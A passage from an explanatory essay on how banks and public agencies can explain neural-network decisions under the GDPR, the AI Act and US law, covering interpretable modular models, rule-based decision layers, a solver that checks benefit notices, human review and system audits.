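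A readable model is probably the best way to meet the GDPR duty to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", because the bank can describe the model itself. If the model has no interaction terms, the bank can also use the CFPB's sample methods for a credit notice. But the model can't provide the justification that administrative law often requires, and some tasks have no good readable model. Decision trees, for example, are unlikely to match a neural network at assessing written business plans.

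### Build the network from separate parts

A neural network can also be modular by design. A neural additive model has a small network for each fact and adds their outputs. If an engineer disables the income network, income's contribution disappears and the other contributions stay the same. The model is therefore both additive and modular, which contradicts premise 4 of the sceptical argument.

Such a model can be small. With 20 facts, each with its own hidden layer of 32 units, it has 1,940 weights and constants, slightly more than the ordinary credit networks that Kostrzewa and Zięba trained. But it can't represent interactions, such as a penalty that applies only when a short credit history and high utilisation occur together.

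Other methods encourage modularity without fixing the parts in advance. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu and colleagues developed, assigns each neuron a position in an imaginary space and penalises long connections. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ determines how much the penalty matters. Neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other, with few connections to other groups. According to Seet and colleagues, this made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

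The drawbacks of building an interpretable model are much greater for language models. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were simpler, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Seet and colleagues doubt that the AI industry would accept lower performance for interpretability alone, and think lower energy use would be a stronger incentive. These drawbacks matter less for a credit model with a few thousand weights.

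A harder problem is that the parts may not match the considerations that matter in law. Penalising long connections produces groups of neurons, but it doesn't ensure that any one group handles payment history. The bank could assign the tasks itself, for example by having one module estimate income from bank statements and another add up debts. But if it then trains the whole system to predict defaults, the income module may learn to output slightly lower figures for applicants born abroad because that improves the predictions, and engineers would still call those figures "income". To prevent this, the bank could train the module separately on verified incomes, then test whether its estimates differ between people who earn the same amount.

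If this works, it would help most when a court needs to know what the network would have done without an unlawful consideration. It would also make the technical documentation the AI Act requires easier to write. It wouldn't guarantee a short letter, because modules can interact in complicated ways, and it wouldn't supply a justification for the decision.

### Let a rule or an official own the reason

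The bank can also keep its network but use it only to estimate facts, and make the decision with a fixed rule. Suppose the network reads the shopkeeper's bank statements and estimates that she earns €2,000 a month. The rule refuses any loan whose monthly repayments would exceed two-fifths of that income, so it refuses hers, which would require €1,000 a month. The bank can accurately explain how it decided by telling her the estimate, the limit and the result. She can correct the estimate without knowing how the network arrived at it. If she really earns €2,600, she can send her accounts, and the repayments will be within the limit.

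This arrangement works because people can check an income without the network, but they can't check a predicted risk of default in the same way. If a rule refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent, a refused applicant has no fact to correct. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself may also count as the automated decision.

A decision-maker can also use rules to check letters. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks notices from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's regulations into logical rules and the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the explanation and the outcome against the rules and the facts of the case. If they conflict,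 it identifies a small set of rules that cause the conflict.

In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because of his income. He earned about $728 a month and received about $1,950 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The solver compared this with a limit of $2,082 and found that the explanation supported the outcome. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a conflict and identified the income rule.

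They tested 50 cases from appeal hearings in this way, each with its original outcome and again with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98 per cent correctly. It was worse at identifying the right legal provision, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

These tests were easy, because a notice that grants benefits because someone earns too much is obviously wrong. Real mistakes can be harder to spot. The San Diego hearing decision lists two income limits, $1,354 and, for households with a special status, $2,082. The man's income exceeded both, but for someone with an income of $1,800, the right answer would depend on which limit applied, and a system that used the wrong one could approve an unlawful notice. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also acknowledge that formal rules can't fully capture discretion or open-ended legal standards.

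The solver checks the notice against the law, not against how the agency made the decision. The bank's original letter to the shopkeeper would pass, even though the officer never applied the rule cited in the letter. A letter about a neural network's decision could be just as false and still pass. Passing is good evidence that a letter states a lawful ground, which matters a lot under the English duty to give reasons. But *Wingfoot*, the GDPR and US credit law require the letter to be true, and passing doesn't show that it is.

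The bank could partly solve this by refusing people only when a rule requires it. A rule that merely permits refusal is not enough. Suppose 100 applicants exceed a limit above which the bank may refuse them, and the bank uses the network to select 60 of them for refusal. It can truthfully tell those 60 that they exceeded the limit, but the limit doesn't explain why it refused them and approved the other 40.

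If an official makes the final decision instead, they may simply approve the computer's result. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, recommended that human involvement be real and not just formal, according to a parliamentary question on the Assemblée nationale's website. The European Court of Justice set more specific requirements for automated checks on air passengers. Officials must review every match individually and without automation, using clear and objective criteria. They must keep records of the review, and its result takes priority over the computer's.

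Caputo suggests that agencies detect officials who approve a system's recommendations without thinking by auditing a random sample of decisions and monitoring how quickly officials approve recommendations and how often they override them. Speed can be revealing, since someone who signs 300 letters in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Override rates are harder to interpret, because even a careful official will rarely overrule a very accurate system. An agency could learn more by adding files with known errors and counting how many the official catches.

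For the most important decisions, Caputo would require officials to write out their own reasons. This may help less than he hopes, since people in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had not made. The agency could reduce the problem by having officials record their own view before they see the network's output. Under French law, an agency that hears an administrative appeal against an algorithm's decision may not rely solely on the algorithm again, so the appeal requires human judgment.

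An official who actually makes the decision can satisfy both the *Chenery* rule that the agency itself must adopt the ground for a decision and the *Pintarich* requirement of a mental process. The GDPR right to an explanation then generally doesn't apply, though the AI Act's right may. If the official merely signs the decision letter, the GDPR right probably does apply, and the letter's reasons may be false.

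### Audit the system

Caputo proposes that courts rely less on explanations of single decisions and more on how well the agency has tested its system. He worries that if agencies must translate a model's output into conventional reasons, they will learn to write convincing explanations that may not be accurate. His proposals are not yet law.

An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" in the official record for each system it relies on. The dossier would describe the system's role in decisions, its training data, its performance for different groups, the stress tests and the plan for monitoring it. It would also log changes and name the people responsible. The agency would have to list the kinds of explanation the system can produce and their known limitations, but the system would not have to be interpretable. If a vendor withheld information, the agency would have to say what was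 missing and why. Houston's school district would have struggled to complete such a dossier.

If an update significantly changed the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups or the system's basic design, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. Caputo reasons that replacing a model can amount to changing the rule the agency applies.

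Overall approval rates can miss such a change. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 old applications through two versions of its network, and each approves 6,000. If 500 applicants have moved from approval to refusal and 500 the other way, 1,000 people get a different answer although the rate is the same. Caputo suggests detecting changes in reasoning by comparing the network's activations on a fixed set of cases before and after the update. This could cause false alarms, because two networks can have different activations but both compute 3x₁ + x₂, and so agree on every applicant. Rerunning old files with one fact changed at a time would be a better test.

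Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set standards and an independent auditor had confirmed it. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed. Caputo expects this to be cheaper than reviewing decisions one by one, because an audit covers many of them. He accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits grows as fast as the complexity of the systems.

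Audits can find problems that individual explanations don't show. An audit could reveal that the network refuses applicants born abroad more often than similar applicants born locally, which the shopkeeper's letter would not. A dossier would also provide much of the documentation the AI Act requires, and would help an American agency show that it had chosen its system rationally.

But a person can't use an average to show that their own result is wrong. Courthouse News reported that Houston's teachers had a right under Texas law to enough detail to show that the district had made a mistake. Statistics about the scores' general reliability would not have given them that. In a passage that Ravitch reproduces, the judge also criticised the system's "house-of-cards" fragility, because one teacher's wrong score could affect the scores of all the others.

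A dossier would not give the shopkeeper the grounds a US agency must state when it denies an application, the explanation the GDPR requires, or the principal reasons in a credit notice. Caputo wants to keep individual explanations. He hopes language models will write better ones, and says these should reflect the actual reasons for the decision. But deferring to audits could still make her case harder to win. If an audit finds that 97 per cent of the network's refusals are correct, 300 of every 10,000 are mistakes. Hers could be one of them even if the system has no specific flaw she could show a court.
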